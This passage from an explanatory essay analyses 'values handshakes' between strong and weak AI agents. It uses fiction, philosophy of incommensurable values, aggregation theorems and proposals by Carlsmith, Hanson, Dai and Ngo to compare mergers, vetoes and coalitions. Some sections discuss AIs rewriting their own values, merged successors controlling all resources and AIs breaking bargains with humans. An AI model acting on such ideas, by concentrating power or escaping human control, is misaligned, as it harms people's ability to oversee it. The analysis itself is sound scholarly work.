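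Another commenter compared asking Akon for an answer to asking Columbus to speak for all of Eurasia, and expected that some humans would be willing to convert. The Superhappies could therefore change only the volunteers, but they would probably reject this because everyone else's children would still feel pain.

### A compromise with every newcomer

The Superhappies would presumably make a similar offer to each new species they met. Suppose they give each newcomer 1% of the weight in the common function and reduce everyone else's weight proportionally. After *n* mergers, their original values keep a weight of 0.99^n, which is about half after 69 mergers and less than 1% after 459. The weight of a species that joined early with 1% would shrink at the same rate. The members at each stage could approve of the next merger by the values they held then, and the result might still horrify the original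 Superhappies.

A shrinking weight does no harm if each newcomer brings enough resources, since a smaller fraction of a larger stock can be the same amount. That reasoning applies to dividing a stock, but the Superhappies want every mind to take on some of every species' values, so each newcomer changes everybody.

Compromising with many strangers can still make sense by a civilisation's original values. *Babyeater's Dilemma*, an online post named after the story, describes a toy model in which any advanced civilisation is equally likely to have each of ten utility functions. A strategy designed for one function scores 10 by that function and 1 by each of the others, while a compromise strategy scores 3 by each of the ten.

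Suppose there is one civilisation of each kind, and each cares equally about what happens in all ten places. If each follows its own strategy, the total for every function is 10 + 9 × 1 = 19. If they all compromise, the total is 30. With *n* kinds of civilisation, the totals are *n* + 9 and 3*n*, so compromise is better only if there are at least five kinds. With three, as in the story, separate strategies give 12 and compromise gives 9.

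The scores are invented, so they can show how the number of strangers can change the answer, but not whether Akon should have accepted. A civilisation that followed the compromise because of the number of strangers would still score it at 3 and know what it had given up. If it rewrote itself to want the compromise above everything else, it would no longer see any loss.

### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster studied how people's desires adjust to their circumstances. He called preferences formed in this way adaptive, like those of the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argued that satisfying people's preferences is not enough to justify an arrangement if they have those preferences because the arrangement left them no alternative. Otherwise, a government could make a poor country better off by getting its citizens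 to want less.

Self-rewriting raises the same problem more sharply, because any successful rewriting can make the changed party approve of it, even one that makes Weak love servitude. So approval cannot be what makes one rewriting acceptable and another wrong. Approval counts as evidence that a change was good only if the changed party could have disapproved.

Elster did not condemn every change of desire, though. He contrasted the fox, whose taste changes without its intending it, with people who deliberately shape their own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists try to do. If Weak chooses to rewrite itself, it is more like the Stoic than the fox. In that case, Weak's earlier choice has to justify the rewriting, because the rewriting guaranteed its later contentment.

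Adaptation also casts doubt on the human case for refusing. Adults who say that suffering gives life its depth have never had the option of living without it, so they may have come to value it because they could not avoid it. The Confessor, who is centuries old, remembers that he did not protest as his grandparents withered and died, because he thought it was normal. The humans' present attachment to pain and their later delight in its absence could both be products of their situation. To decide between them, we would have to examine the reasons for each view instead of counting how many people hold it.

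### Can consent before the change justify it?

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt consent even when it comes before the change. She imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. Your friends who already did it tell you they love their new lives and would never go back. But you cannot know what being a vampire is like until you become one, and your friends may love it only because becoming vampires changed them.

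Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it, such as the taste of a new fruit. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what you care about most. Becoming a vampire does both, and Paul thinks that having a first child can too. You cannot work out beforehand how the new life would feel, and you also have to decide whether your present or your future preferences should count.

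The Superhappies' gift to humanity is an extreme example. It is a kind of love that their translation program has no words for, and it appears in the negotiations as "untranslatable 2", so Akon could hardly give informed consent to it.

An AI with an explicit utility function might avoid much of this difficulty. Weak can calculate from the merged function that all 100 units would go to Strong's purposes, without first experiencing what it is like to want that. A simple maximiser also judges by its current values, so it has no trouble choosing which values to use.

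Paul suggests that people can still choose a new life rationally if they choose it to discover what it is like. That may be a good enough reason for an adventurous person to become a vampire, but it is a poor reason for a commander to accept a merger on behalf of a species.

Mill raised a different doubt about prior consent. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery should have no force, because the principle of freedom cannot require that he "should be free not to be free". Mill reasoned that we normally respect people's choices because we respect their liberty. A person who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, so the usual reason for respecting his choice no longer applies.

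Self-rewriting resembles a contract to become a slave, because Weak uses its authority over its own goals to end that authority. The slave is worse off in one respect, since he keeps his own wishes while his master frustrates them. But he can resent his master and escape if he gets a chance, whereas a rewritten Weak would resist anyone who tried to change it back.

Mill's argument allows some irrevocable choices. People have children or donate a kidney, and hardly anyone thinks these choices are invalid because they're permanent. These choices leave the person free to decide most other things. If Weak adopted one of Strong's goals but could still revise its others, that might be more like having a child than entering slavery.

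### Education and moral growth

If approval never counted when the change had produced it, we could hardly defend education. Nobody asks small children for consent before teaching them to read or to share their toys. As adults they may be grateful, partly because the lessons shaped what they now care about. Adults also change through friendship, books and arguments, without agreeing in advance to the values they end up with.

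One difference between educating someone and rewriting their values is that education often fails. Some pupils hate the music their teachers loved, and some people reject the religion they grew up in. Teachers cannot guarantee gratitude, so a pupil's gratitude is some evidence of good teaching. Indoctrination is closer to rewriting, because indoctrinators try to prevent any response but approval. The speed of the change matters less, since a sect may spend twenty years shaping a child, while a single conversation can give someone a good reason to change their mind.

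Children also have to get their values from somewhere. A child has no mature values yet, so leaving it untaught would not preserve any. But Weak already has mature values, as do the humans and the adult Babyeaters in the story.

A good teacher also changes a child for the child's own sake. The Superhappies want to end human pain partly because they believe it is bad for humans, and one could defend that as a very forceful kind of education. But humans would come to want to eat infants only as a concession to the Babyeaters, and nobody in the story claims this would be good for humans. In a values handshake, Weak takes on Strong's goals purely as part of a bargain, so the comparison with education does little to justify it.

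Moral growth is harder to distinguish from rewriting, because the earlier self may have opposed the change. Suppose a slave owner becomes an abolitionist. He approves of his new values, though he would once have fought against them. Most people would call this growth, but his approval cannot be the reason, since an abolitionist who became a slave owner might approve of his change too. A better reason is that the former owner can point to considerations that were available to him before he changed, such as facts about the lives of slaves that he had refused to face.

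The species in the story try to persuade each other as well. The Babyeaters send the humans a long, careful argument for eating their own children. They argue, among other things, that harsher selection would make humans evolve faster and survive longer. The argument convinces nobody, and the crew see little hope of persuading the Babyeaters in return. When two parties share too few starting points for argument to work, rewriting may be the only way to bring their values together, but it then lacks the kind of justification that the former slave owner can give. Weak might still accept new values because the deal serves its old goals. In that case, the terms have to be good by Weak's old values, and its later approval is irrelevant.

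Humans and Superhappies have more in common, and the Confessor believes that humanity once came close to taking the Superhappies' path. Volunteers could therefore try the change for a year, after which the Superhappies would restore the volunteers' old values but leave their memories intact. The volunteers would then know more about the new life than Paul's would-be vampire does, and they would not be judging it by the new values. If they asked to change again, their approval would count for a lot. An AI could run a similar trial by saving a copy of its original values before rewriting itself, but the trial would protect Weak only if Strong let Weak refuse at the end.

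## Can one merged objective hold values that resist a common scale?

Every calculation so far has assumed that Weak can put a number on each thing it cares about. A paperclip maximiser could do this easily, but people often can't. A couple asked to value their marriage in units of farmland might be unable to answer, or might refuse. If some values can't be put on a common scale, a merged utility function could misstate them even before anyone argues about weights.

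### Values without a common unit

Isaiah Berlin was the best-known defender of value pluralism, the view that there are many fundamental values and they do not all reduce to one. In a 1958 lecture, which *Positive versus Negative Liberty* reprints in part, he wrote that people face choices between "ends equally ultimate", and that achieving some means sacrificing others. Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) gives the example of justice and mercy. A judge might have to punish a criminal to be just but forgive the same criminal to be merciful.

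Pluralism alone doesn't rule out measuring values on a single scale. A parcel's size and weight differ, yet a post office can convert both into a price. Chang calls two values incommensurable if no single unit measures both, but adds that people may still be able to rank them. For example, someone can be sure that saving a life matters more than a good dinner without being able to say how many dinners saving a life is worth.

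A merger runs into trouble when a party cannot rank some options at all. A party that can consistently rank every lottery over outcomes doesn't pose this problem, because expected utility theory can represent its preferences with numbers that only summarise them.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Suppose she thinks neither career is better than the other. If they were equally good, raising the lawyer's salary by $1,000 should make law the better choice. But she considers the raise and still doesn't think law is better, so the careers were not equally good. Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

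No utility function can represent this person's judgement, because if it assigns the two careers the same number, the raise makes one better, and if it assigns them different numbers, one was already better before the raise.

Philosophers disagree about what the example shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some think one career is better and she doesn't know which. Others, including John Broome, think "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one career is better. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate.

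Chang thinks that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Chang doubts that any one small step could turn two artists who can be compared into two who can't. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and so on a par.

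If the problem is only ignorance, a well-informed successor might find out which career is better. On the other accounts there is no right number to find, so whoever drafts the merged utility function has to choose a number.

### Prices and terms of a deal

The objection to merging such values has three steps:

1. To add the parties' values together, a successor needs a number for every outcome from each party, and a rate of exchange between the parties.
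2. Some parties hold values that have no such numbers.
3. A weighted sum that includes those values must therefore attribute comparisons to the parties that they do not make.

The first premise is true of any single weighted sum. The small-improvement argument supports the second, and Raz gave a further reason to accept it. He imagined someone being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Many people would be indignant at the offer. Raz thought that refusing to compare a spouse's companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of that kind of companionship. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, since he thought that a person who takes the money need not be acting against reason.

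Chang doubts that refusing to sell a friendship shows that friendship and money can't be compared. People who would never sell a friendship would often pay to have one. If the two were incomparable, neither trade should look better than the other. The difference suggests that these people rank friendship far above money.

A merger can give a value little protection even if one party rates it very highly. Suppose Weak has a shrine that it rates at 1,000 points, on a scale where both parties score one point per unit of resource. If the merged objective gives Strong a weight of 0.99 and Weak a weight of 0.01, the successor demolishes the shrine once doing so gains Strong more than about 10.1 units. If Weak instead rated the shrine at infinity, it would outweigh everything Strong wanted, even at a 1% weight, and Strong would refuse to merge.

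A defender of mergers can accept both premises and reject the conclusion, because the numbers need not be judgements of worth. Suppose a brother and sister each get 100 points to bid on their late mother's belongings. The sister bids 60 on the piano and 40 on the letters. She is using the points to reach a settlement, not claiming that the letters are two-thirds as valuable as the piano. Chang finds a hint of this idea in Aristotle, who denied that money measures all value but thought a stipulated unit might do well enough for "practical purposes".

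The reply works well for the siblings because they stop using their points once they have divided the belongings, but a successor keeps using its numbers. Weak may have chosen 1,000 points because it could not imagine a project worth more than that. If the successor later finds 11 units of resource under the shrine, it will demolish the shrine, although Weak never meant that it would give up the shrine for enough resources. For someone who shares Raz's view of marriage, just agreeing to a number might already do some of the damage.

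Still, refusing to state a price doesn't always avoid setting one. Chang discusses a government deciding whether to require expensive safety equipment in workplaces. If lives and money have no common unit, no calculation can accurately compare them. But the officials have to decide anyway, and someone could work out from a series of their decisions roughly how much they were willing to spend to save a life.

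### Merging without a complete ranking

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) gives a way to combine the preferences of parties that cannot rank every pair of options. It represents each party with a set of utility functions instead of one. The party considers option A at least as good as option B only if every function in its set gives A at least as high an expected utility. If the functions conflict, the party leaves the two options unranked.

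Two functions are enough to reproduce the choice of careers:

| | Law | Law with the raise | Clarinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Second function | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Both functions rank law with the raise above law without it. But the first ranks both versions of law above the clarinet and the second ranks both below it, so the raise doesn't settle the choice.

Danan and colleagues then extend Harsanyi's theorem. They assume that whenever every party considers A at least as good as B, the successor does too. They prove that, under a technical condition, each of the successor's utility functions is a weighted sum of one utility function from each party's set. The successor can have many such functions, so it does not need a complete ranking.

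But this condition also allows the successor to be more decisive than the parties. Suppose Weak cannot decide whether a valley should hold a forest or a library, while Strong slightly prefers the library. Whoever drafts the agreement could keep only those of Weak's utility functions that favour the library. The successor would still follow every preference the parties share.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a condition that stops the drafter from throwing away the functions that favour the forest. If no party considers A at least as good as B, the successor must not do so either. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every way of choosing one function from each party, some weighted sum of the chosen functions is among the successor's functions. The proof assumes that all the functions agree on a strict ranking of at least one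 pair of outcomes, such as peace over total ruin.

This gives Weak less than it may seem to. Suppose one of Weak's functions gives the forest 2 points and the library 1, and another reverses these scores. The library is worth *g* points more than the forest to Strong. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the successor ranks the forest first on any of its functions only if:

0.01 > 0.99 · g

So *g* must be below about 0.0101. If Strong cares any more than that, all the successor's functions favour the library and Weak's indecision has no effect. Weak's weight could also be lower than 1%. Kurata and Nakamura require only that no weight is negative and that they are not all zero, so a successor could give Weak a weight of zero in every sum and still meet their condition. The version of Harsanyi's theorem that Greaves describes at least keeps every weight above zero.

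The successor still has to act when its functions conflict. Sen holds that a choice is justified if no alternative is better, so the successor could pick either the forest or the library. A known weakness of this rule is that it seems to permit a series of swaps that leaves a person worse off than she began. Someone who can't rank law and music might swap a good legal career for a slightly worse musical one, then swap that for a legal career slightly worse than the first. Broome thinks she can avoid the problem by treating her first choice as a decision against the worse careers too, unless she openly repudiates it.

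A successor could follow a similar rule, but someone would have to write it. If the agreement required the successor to do whatever suited Strong whenever the options were unranked, Weak would gain very little from the incomplete ranking.

### Representing a view and acting on it

Researchers who train language models face a similar gap between describing disagreement and deciding what to do about it. Those who work on pluralistic alignment hold that a model should learn how people disagree instead of averaging their disagreements away. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works in this and neighbouring areas, and distinguishes three related aims that call for different evidence of success.

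They illustrate these aims with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their example, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current rules. A model with the first aim, Overton pluralism, would set out all three positions. A steerable model would reason faithfully from whichever perspective a user specified, such as that of someone with limited mobility. A distributional model would give the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

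Wu and Bodhwani stress that representing the range of people's preferences is different from finding one broadly acceptable answer. The city still has to close a street to cars or leave it open, and a fair summary of the three positions doesn't settle which. Similarly, a successor could describe Weak's values perfectly and never devote any resources to them.

Even a model's description of people's views may be less accurate than its overall figures suggest. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' views still predicts correctly that half of all people choose A. Errors about a very small group are even easier to miss. If a model described 99% of people perfectly but reversed the unanimous view of the other 1%, its overall figures would be off by only one percentage point.

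Of the works surveyed, 29 clearly stated both which kind of pluralism they pursued and whose views they used as the standard. Only four of them tried to cover the range of people's views, and all four did so for a whole population. Wu and Bodhwani found none that did so for a particular subgroup or country.

### Values that a share can't satisfy

Suppose a weak party has agreed on numbers and secured 1% of the resources. How much that 1% is worth to the party depends on whether its values concern its own share or the whole world.

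If Weak wants a forest without machines, one unit of land gives it one unit of forest, whatever Strong does with the other 99. Suppose instead that Weak wants nobody anywhere to suffer, and that Strong's factories cause 10 cases of suffering on each unit of land. Factories on all 100 units would cause 1,000 cases, and keeping one unit free of them would leave 990. If Weak cares about the number of cases, it gets 1% of what it wanted. But if only a world entirely without suffering would satisfy it, it would gain nothing even from 99 factory-free units.

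Weak could try to trade its land for changes to Strong's factories. Suppose it takes 0.02 units of resources to make the factories on one unit of land harmless, so fixing all 100 would take 2 units. Weak can offer only one unit, which is enough to fix half. If Weak cares about the number of cases of suffering, this is an excellent deal, because it leaves 500 cases instead of 990. If Weak wants no suffering at all, the deal is worthless, and it would rather have a 1% chance of controlling everything.

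Some world-wide values concern what people are willing to do. Suppose Weak believes that nobody should ever be willing to trade away something sacred. A successor that maximises a weighted sum with finite numbers is willing to trade away anything in the sum for enough of something else, so it breaks this rule even if it never makes such a trade. The parties could write an absolute prohibition into the agreement instead, but that would give Weak a veto, which is much more than a 1% weight. Strong might still agree if it seldom wanted anything the prohibition covered.

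The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses these conflicts in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, where he uses "meddling preferences" to mean preferences about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs. Liberal societies usually ask people not to act on such preferences. But most theories of how good the world is count what happens everywhere, including in spaces that belong to others. The Superhappies, who want to end everyone's pain, would not be content to end it only in their own territory.

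This makes a division of territory less neutral than it looks, because it suits a party that wants to be left alone far better than one that cares about strangers. Carlsmith accepts that liberalism is not neutral here. He also thinks some interference is right, since nobody may torture a child even in their own home.

### Is diversity worth keeping for its own sake?

When the last speakers of a language raise their children in another one, the children may benefit and nobody may complain. Many people still regret losing the language. If that regret is justified, a merger could destroy something valuable even if both parties got everything they bargained for.

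A defender of mergers could answer that anyone who values diversity can include it in their own utility function. But diversity is a value about the whole world, so a weak party that cares about it faces the same problem as one that wants to end all suffering. It's also doubtful that variety is always worth having, since a universe of paperclips and thumbtacks hardly seems better than one of paperclips alone.

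Carlsmith's case for tolerating other values would hold even if variety weren't good in itself. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to fill their homes and warehouses with paperclips. They don't harm anyone, so by ordinary liberal standards their hobby is their own business, like collecting stamps. He thinks a person who woke up among peaceful aliens devoted to paperclips should mostly leave them alone too, because decent people give some weight to what others want, even when they think the goal is pointless.

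Carlsmith then supposes that the sect becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, only through honest work and fair trade. Most of the future's resources will go into paperclips, though everyone else will keep ample space. He would consider this a catastrophic waste. But he thinks it is a very different problem from a group killing people and taking their property, and does not justify the same violent response. On this view, how Strong got its 99 units matters as well as what it does with them.

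He also argues that humans should not automatically be the only ones with a say in the future. If people excluded AI systems that matter morally just because their values differ, the same reasoning would justify excluding many humans.

Another essay in the series considers the fear that value is fragile, meaning that a very powerful agent with slightly wrong goals might produce a worthless world. This fear can seem like a good reason to put a single, correct utility function in charge. Carlsmith points out that if only exactly the right values will do, each person also has to distrust everyone else, and even their own future self after reading an influential book. For example, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power the first group might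 fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and he notes that nobody has shown how quickly value falls as goals diverge. But if value is even somewhat fragile, misstating Weak's values in a merged utility function becomes more dangerous as the successor becomes more powerful. If several parties kept control of different places, one error would at least not spread everywhere.

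Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) also defend separate arrangements in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They question what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational agents would eventually agree on a single ethics if they talked long enough under ideal conditions. They treat disagreement as permanent and want institutions to manage it. They propose letting communities adapt AI systems to their own norms and dividing authority among several centres.

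This is a good reply to anyone who wants to wait for agreement before sharing power, but it is weaker against a values handshake, which doesn't assume that the parties will ever agree. Strong and Weak can combine their goals even if each thinks the other's are absurd. The conflict with Leibo and colleagues is over authority, because a merger replaces several decision-making centres with one.

Some political theorists, such as William Galston, have tried to derive tolerance from value pluralism. They argue that if there are many good ways to live and no common measure ranks them, people should be free to choose among them. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* rejects this argument. One difficulty is that tolerance is only one value among many, and if nothing ranks it against unity or glory, a Strong that prefers glory can be a pluralist too.

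### Values that deserve no share

A share of territory would easily satisfy a sadist who wants to torture people on his own land, so being easy to satisfy in this way doesn't show that a value deserves a share. Carlsmith would not tolerate torture chambers or slavery on anybody's land. He judges a practice by whether it violates other people's boundaries, not by how worthless it seems to outsiders, which rules out the sadist but not the paperclip sect.

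A merger could make such values more dangerous. Suppose the sadist enters with a weight of 1%, and the successor can create new minds to suffer. If creating them would take nothing from the other parties and none of those parties cared about suffering, Harsanyi's third condition would require the successor to create them. The victims would have no weight in the sum because they did not exist when the parties agreed to merge.

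There may be strategic reasons to concede something even to a hateful party. A compromise with Tomasik's Farmer Joe might avoid a war, although his defence of slavery deserves no respect. The parties could also keep his harmless values, such as his farming and songs, and leave out the slavery. That works only if he can care about farming and songs without slavery. The Babyeaters probably could not separate their values in this way.

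Strong may also be tempted to misuse the power to exclude evil values. If it alone decides which values are evil, it can call any inconvenient value evil. Requiring it to point to a victim would limit this, but the parties may disagree about who counts as one. The Superhappies, for example, count every human child who has scraped a knee. Carlsmith admits that drawing the line takes work and probably relies on specifically human values. The parties can't use the weighted sum to draw it, because they have to decide whose values to include before they can calculate the sum.

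## What arrangements would let a weak party remain a separate party?

Much of Weak's loss in a full merger comes from having nobody left to act for it. The parties could avoid this by merging only partly or not at all, but they would give up some of the savings that make a merger attractive, and those savings can be large.

### What a full merger saves

Suppose Weak owns a mine and can dig a load of ore for $2. The ore is worth $10 to Strong when Strong is building ships and $4 when it isn't, and only Strong knows which. If Weak thinks the two cases are equally likely, it does best to charge $10. It then sells half the time, for an average profit of $4, while at $4 it would always sell but make a profit of only $2. So whenever Strong isn't building ships, the ore stays in the ground, although it is worth twice what it costs to dig. On average, the pair misses a fifth of the possible gain.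 A merged successor would know whether it was building ships, and would dig the ore either way.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai adds that agency costs and the other costs of coordinating people grow faster than a company's headcount, which is why companies stop growing at some size. A company staffed by AIs that all shared its chief executive's aims would avoid almost all of these costs. Considering output alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of a single AI shouldn't control everything.

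Separate parties also must monitor each other for as long as their agreement lasts, whereas merging parties inspect the successor once. If monitoring uses 0.1 units a year, after ten years it will have used as much as Weak owns.

Finally, a merger prevents a third power from turning Weak and Strong against each other. While they are separate, a third power could attack Weak and offer Strong half the loot, or pay Weak to spy on Strong. After a merger, all 100 units can be used to defend Weak's old resources. This gives even Weak a serious reason to merge, provided that the terms pass some of the benefit on to Weak's purposes.

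### Dividing the resources and trading

If Strong takes 99 units and Weak takes 1, they can recover some of what they lose by staying apart by trading with each other. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss such trades between groups with different moral views in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but can buy most of the coins, because he wants them far more than most of their owners do.

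Some reasons to trade would remain in a very advanced society. Groups may want different natural resources, or want them in different places. They may also differ in patience or attitude to risk. Suppose Strong values a unit of resources today ten times as much as a unit next century, while Weak values both equally. Weak can then trade its unit today for five units next century. Both gain, and Weak ends up with five times what it started with, without anyone giving weight to its values.

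On a larger scale, a group with ordinary tastes might take the Milky Way while a group of utilitarians takes the other galaxies it can reach, and each could get nearly everything it wants. Two groups can also sometimes share the same resources. For example, a group that cares only about bliss and one that cares mostly about wisdom might create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

Two parties gain much less from trade when their values are linear and they need the same resources for different ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who both value worship but worship different gods. Each would gain more from trading with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper, because no single act of worship serves both gods.

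Trade also doesn't protect what Weak owns. Strong will buy it only if taking it would leave Strong worse off than paying, either because Weak can fight or because someone else would intervene.

### Law and property

Hanson hoped that the law would protect the weaker party. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he describes asking his students what kind of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Hanson thought this was a mistake, and compared the question to choosing a country to move to. People would look for a place where they could prosper without fear of theft or violence. Few would look for a sickly population, or study how the locals answer surveys about their values.

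As long as robots are not much more capable than humans, Hanson wants them to be able and law-abiding, because such robots make good trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be more like retired people choosing where to live on their savings, and will mainly need neighbours who respect property. He therefore hopes robots will keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves.

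The argument depends mostly on the same law protecting strong and weak parties, because Weak is safe when the strong need that law for themselves. Suppose there are several strong parties, and each gains 20 units from a law that all of them obey. Seizing Weak's one unit isn't worthwhile for any of them if it raises the chance that the law collapses by more than 5%.

This protection disappears if the strong no longer need law, as Dai expects of AIs that can merge, or if they can exclude the weak from it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. The rules helped the Europeans avoid fighting one another but gave Africans almost no protection.

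Newcomers with votes could also overturn the law, a danger Hanson himself mentions. One reader of *Prefer Law To Values* replied that fair markets have existed only where something stopped the powerful from cheating, so the law would have to prevent anyone from centralising power.

Law has one clear advantage over a merged utility function. Weak can see whether Strong has crossed its boundary, but it is very hard to see whether a successor gives Weak's values a weight of 0.01. Hanson makes a similar point in *Chalmers Reply #2*. The philosopher David Chalmers's ideal is for people to be able to prove that AI systems, and any systems those go on to create, will always have benign values. Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer for each older generation to pay the younger one, under enforceable contracts, to preserve specific loyalties. The older generation would still need courts that could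 enforce those contracts after it lost power.

### A merger with a guaranteed minimum

The parties could merge but require the successor to spend at least *m* units on Weak's purposes. With linear utilities and the usual weights, the successor's problem becomes:

maximise 0.99 · (100 − x) + 0.01 · x, subject to x ≥ m

The best choice is x = m, so Weak gets exactly its minimum. For a party with a modest goal, this is much better than a weighted sum, which gave Weak nothing when it needed 1.02 units to complete its goal. A minimum of 1.02 units gives Weak everything it wants.

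MacAskill and Moorhouse favour something similar on a cosmic scale. Some moral views are easy to satisfy, and they think people should aim for a future that is nearly ideal by the standards of many of these views, which could take only a small fraction of all resources. They also suggest that the timing of a bargain matters, because a party that still lacks comforts might settle for them and leave the rest to others, but once it is very rich, it may want every further galaxy as much as the last. Weak should therefore probably ask for its minimum early.

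Each guaranteed unit lowers the successor's score by 0.98, so the successor has a reason to meet the requirement with as little loss to its score as possible. If the agreement specifies units of land, the successor may set aside the worst land for Weak's purposes. If the agreement specifies Weak's satisfaction, the successor has to rely on a record of Weak's values, and that record may be inaccurate.

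If the parties gave the minimum absolute priority, their successor would have to keep reducing even tiny risks to it. Suppose one storehouse leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing Weak's unit, a second reduces this to one in a million, and a third to one in a billion. The successor would keep building storehouses until nothing was left for Strong's purposes. Strong would therefore insist on a limit, such as a 99.9% chance that Weak gets its unit. Weak would be mistaken to accept an average of one unit instead, because a 1% chance of 100 units also satisfies that.

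A minimum preserves Weak's effect on the world without preserving Weak itself. For someone to be able to complain about the worst land, the parties would have to keep Weak running as a trustee, with access to the successor's accounts and some power to act on what it finds.

### A veto over a short list

Weak could hold that power as a veto. The successor could act freely but would need Weak's permission for a few listed acts, such as demolishing Weak's shrine, changing its minimum or rewriting its values. Forethought warns that under majority rule, a majority could ban things that it hardly cares about but a minority values highly. A veto would prevent this for anything on the list.

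A veto also gives Weak bargaining power. If Strong would gain 30 units from a project that needs Weak's permission, and Weak would lose almost nothing, Weak can still refuse until it gets a large share of the gain, such as 15 units under an equal split. Strong will therefore want the veto to cover only a few matters that are vital to Weak and seldom important to Strong.

Vetoes also block projects much more often as the number of parties grows. If ten weak parties each hold a veto over the same project, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the project goes ahead only about 35% of the time.

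A veto can't make the successor do anything, so Weak could starve while the successor respected every item on the list. The successor might also advance Strong's old purposes in a way that nobody thought to list, or pressure Weak until it agreed. A veto works best with a minimum that gives Weak enough to live on while it refuses.

### Members that go on deciding

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed a more thorough alternative, which he calls coalitional agency. In this theory, an agent consists of smaller agents that have their own goals and keep bargaining with each other. Ngo thinks it may describe people and countries as well as AIs. In *Coalitional agency*, he points out that his childhood goals still influence what he does, although his adult self is much more capable. He also notes that the United States began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central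 power ever since.

Ngo, who developed the theory further in 2025, objects that a weighted sum has no mechanism for respecting each party's interests separately once they have merged. The parties also can't foresee every situation the successor will face, so they can't agree in advance on what it should do in each. He suggests that they instead bargain over decision procedures that are incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following them honestly.

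Two children can divide a cake by having one cut and the other choose. The child who cuts has no reason to lie about which parts are best, because an uneven cut only hurts that child. Strong would reject this procedure, since it gives each side about half. But Ngo also discusses a procedure that can account for unequal power. Each member names its favourite option, and one of these is drawn at random, with each member's chance proportional to its share of the votes.

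With 1% of the votes, Weak would have a 1% chance of winning each draw. If a single draw decided all 100 units, Weak would have a 99% chance of getting nothing. If the coalition instead held 500 separate draws for 0.2 units each, Weak would still expect one unit in total, but its chance of getting nothing would fall to about 0.7%. A party that fears total loss would much prefer the separate draws.

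The members can often do better than the draw. For example, each side's favourite option might be worth 1 to itself and 0 to the other, while a compromise is worth 0.995 to Strong and 0.3 to Weak. The draw gives Strong an expected 0.99 and Weak 0.01, so both would rather vote for the compromise. Ngo acknowledges that members who know they will bargain have a reason to begin with extreme demands.

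He proposes different procedures for other tasks. Members could bet on their predictions in a market, so that those who know more have more influence over what the coalition believes. They could also bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward it earns, which discourages them from exaggerating how good the plan is.

Ngo's critics defended ordinary utility maximisers with the arguments described earlier, that linear parties can draw lots over which successor to build, or build one that favours whichever party takes fewer resources to satisfy. Ngo answered that the loser would want to break the deal as soon as it knew it would get nothing. An outsider could also change the result by selling the successor cheap supplies on condition that they went to one of the parties.

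Staying separate inside one agent also has drawbacks. Hanson describes organisational rot, in which the parts of an organisation gradually become entangled until it works badly. Ngo worries that coalitions are prone to this because many members have a say in each decision. He suggests giving each member a clearly bounded area of responsibility or reorganising from time to time, but members may not trust a reorganisation that comes from the top.

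It is also unclear what would make the stronger members keep their agreements. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests that an agent which breaks its past self's promises gives its future self a reason to do the same, so every version gains from a habit of keeping promises. He hopes AIs might honour bargains with humans for related reasons, since doing so would require little of them, but he warns against wishful thinking. One reader supported him with the example of the Persian and Roman empires, which often respected the local religions and customs of peoples who surrendered.

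### The arrangements compared

| | Effect on outcomes | Standing as an agent | Exit | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full merger | Whatever the merged function favours, possibly nothing | None | None | Once, at signing |
| Division and trade | Control of its own share while peace lasts | Full | From any later deal | At signing and for each trade |
| Shared law | Control of its property while courts protect it | Full, with a right to sue | From contracts, but perhaps not from the law | To contracts, but perhaps not to the law |
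| Merger with a minimum | At least the minimum | None, unless a trustee survives | None | Once, at signing |
| Merger with a veto | Can block listed acts | Limited to the list | None | For each listed act |
| Coalition | Depends on the procedure | Remains as a member | Only if the rules allow it | To the procedure, but not to each decision |

Division gives Weak the most independence, but it forgoes the most savings and gives Weak little help if Strong attacks. A coalition looks like the best compromise for a party that wants to keep influencing decisions it can't foresee, but it is the least developed of these proposals, and Ngo describes his work on it as vague and tentative.

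### Would separate parties lose the competition?

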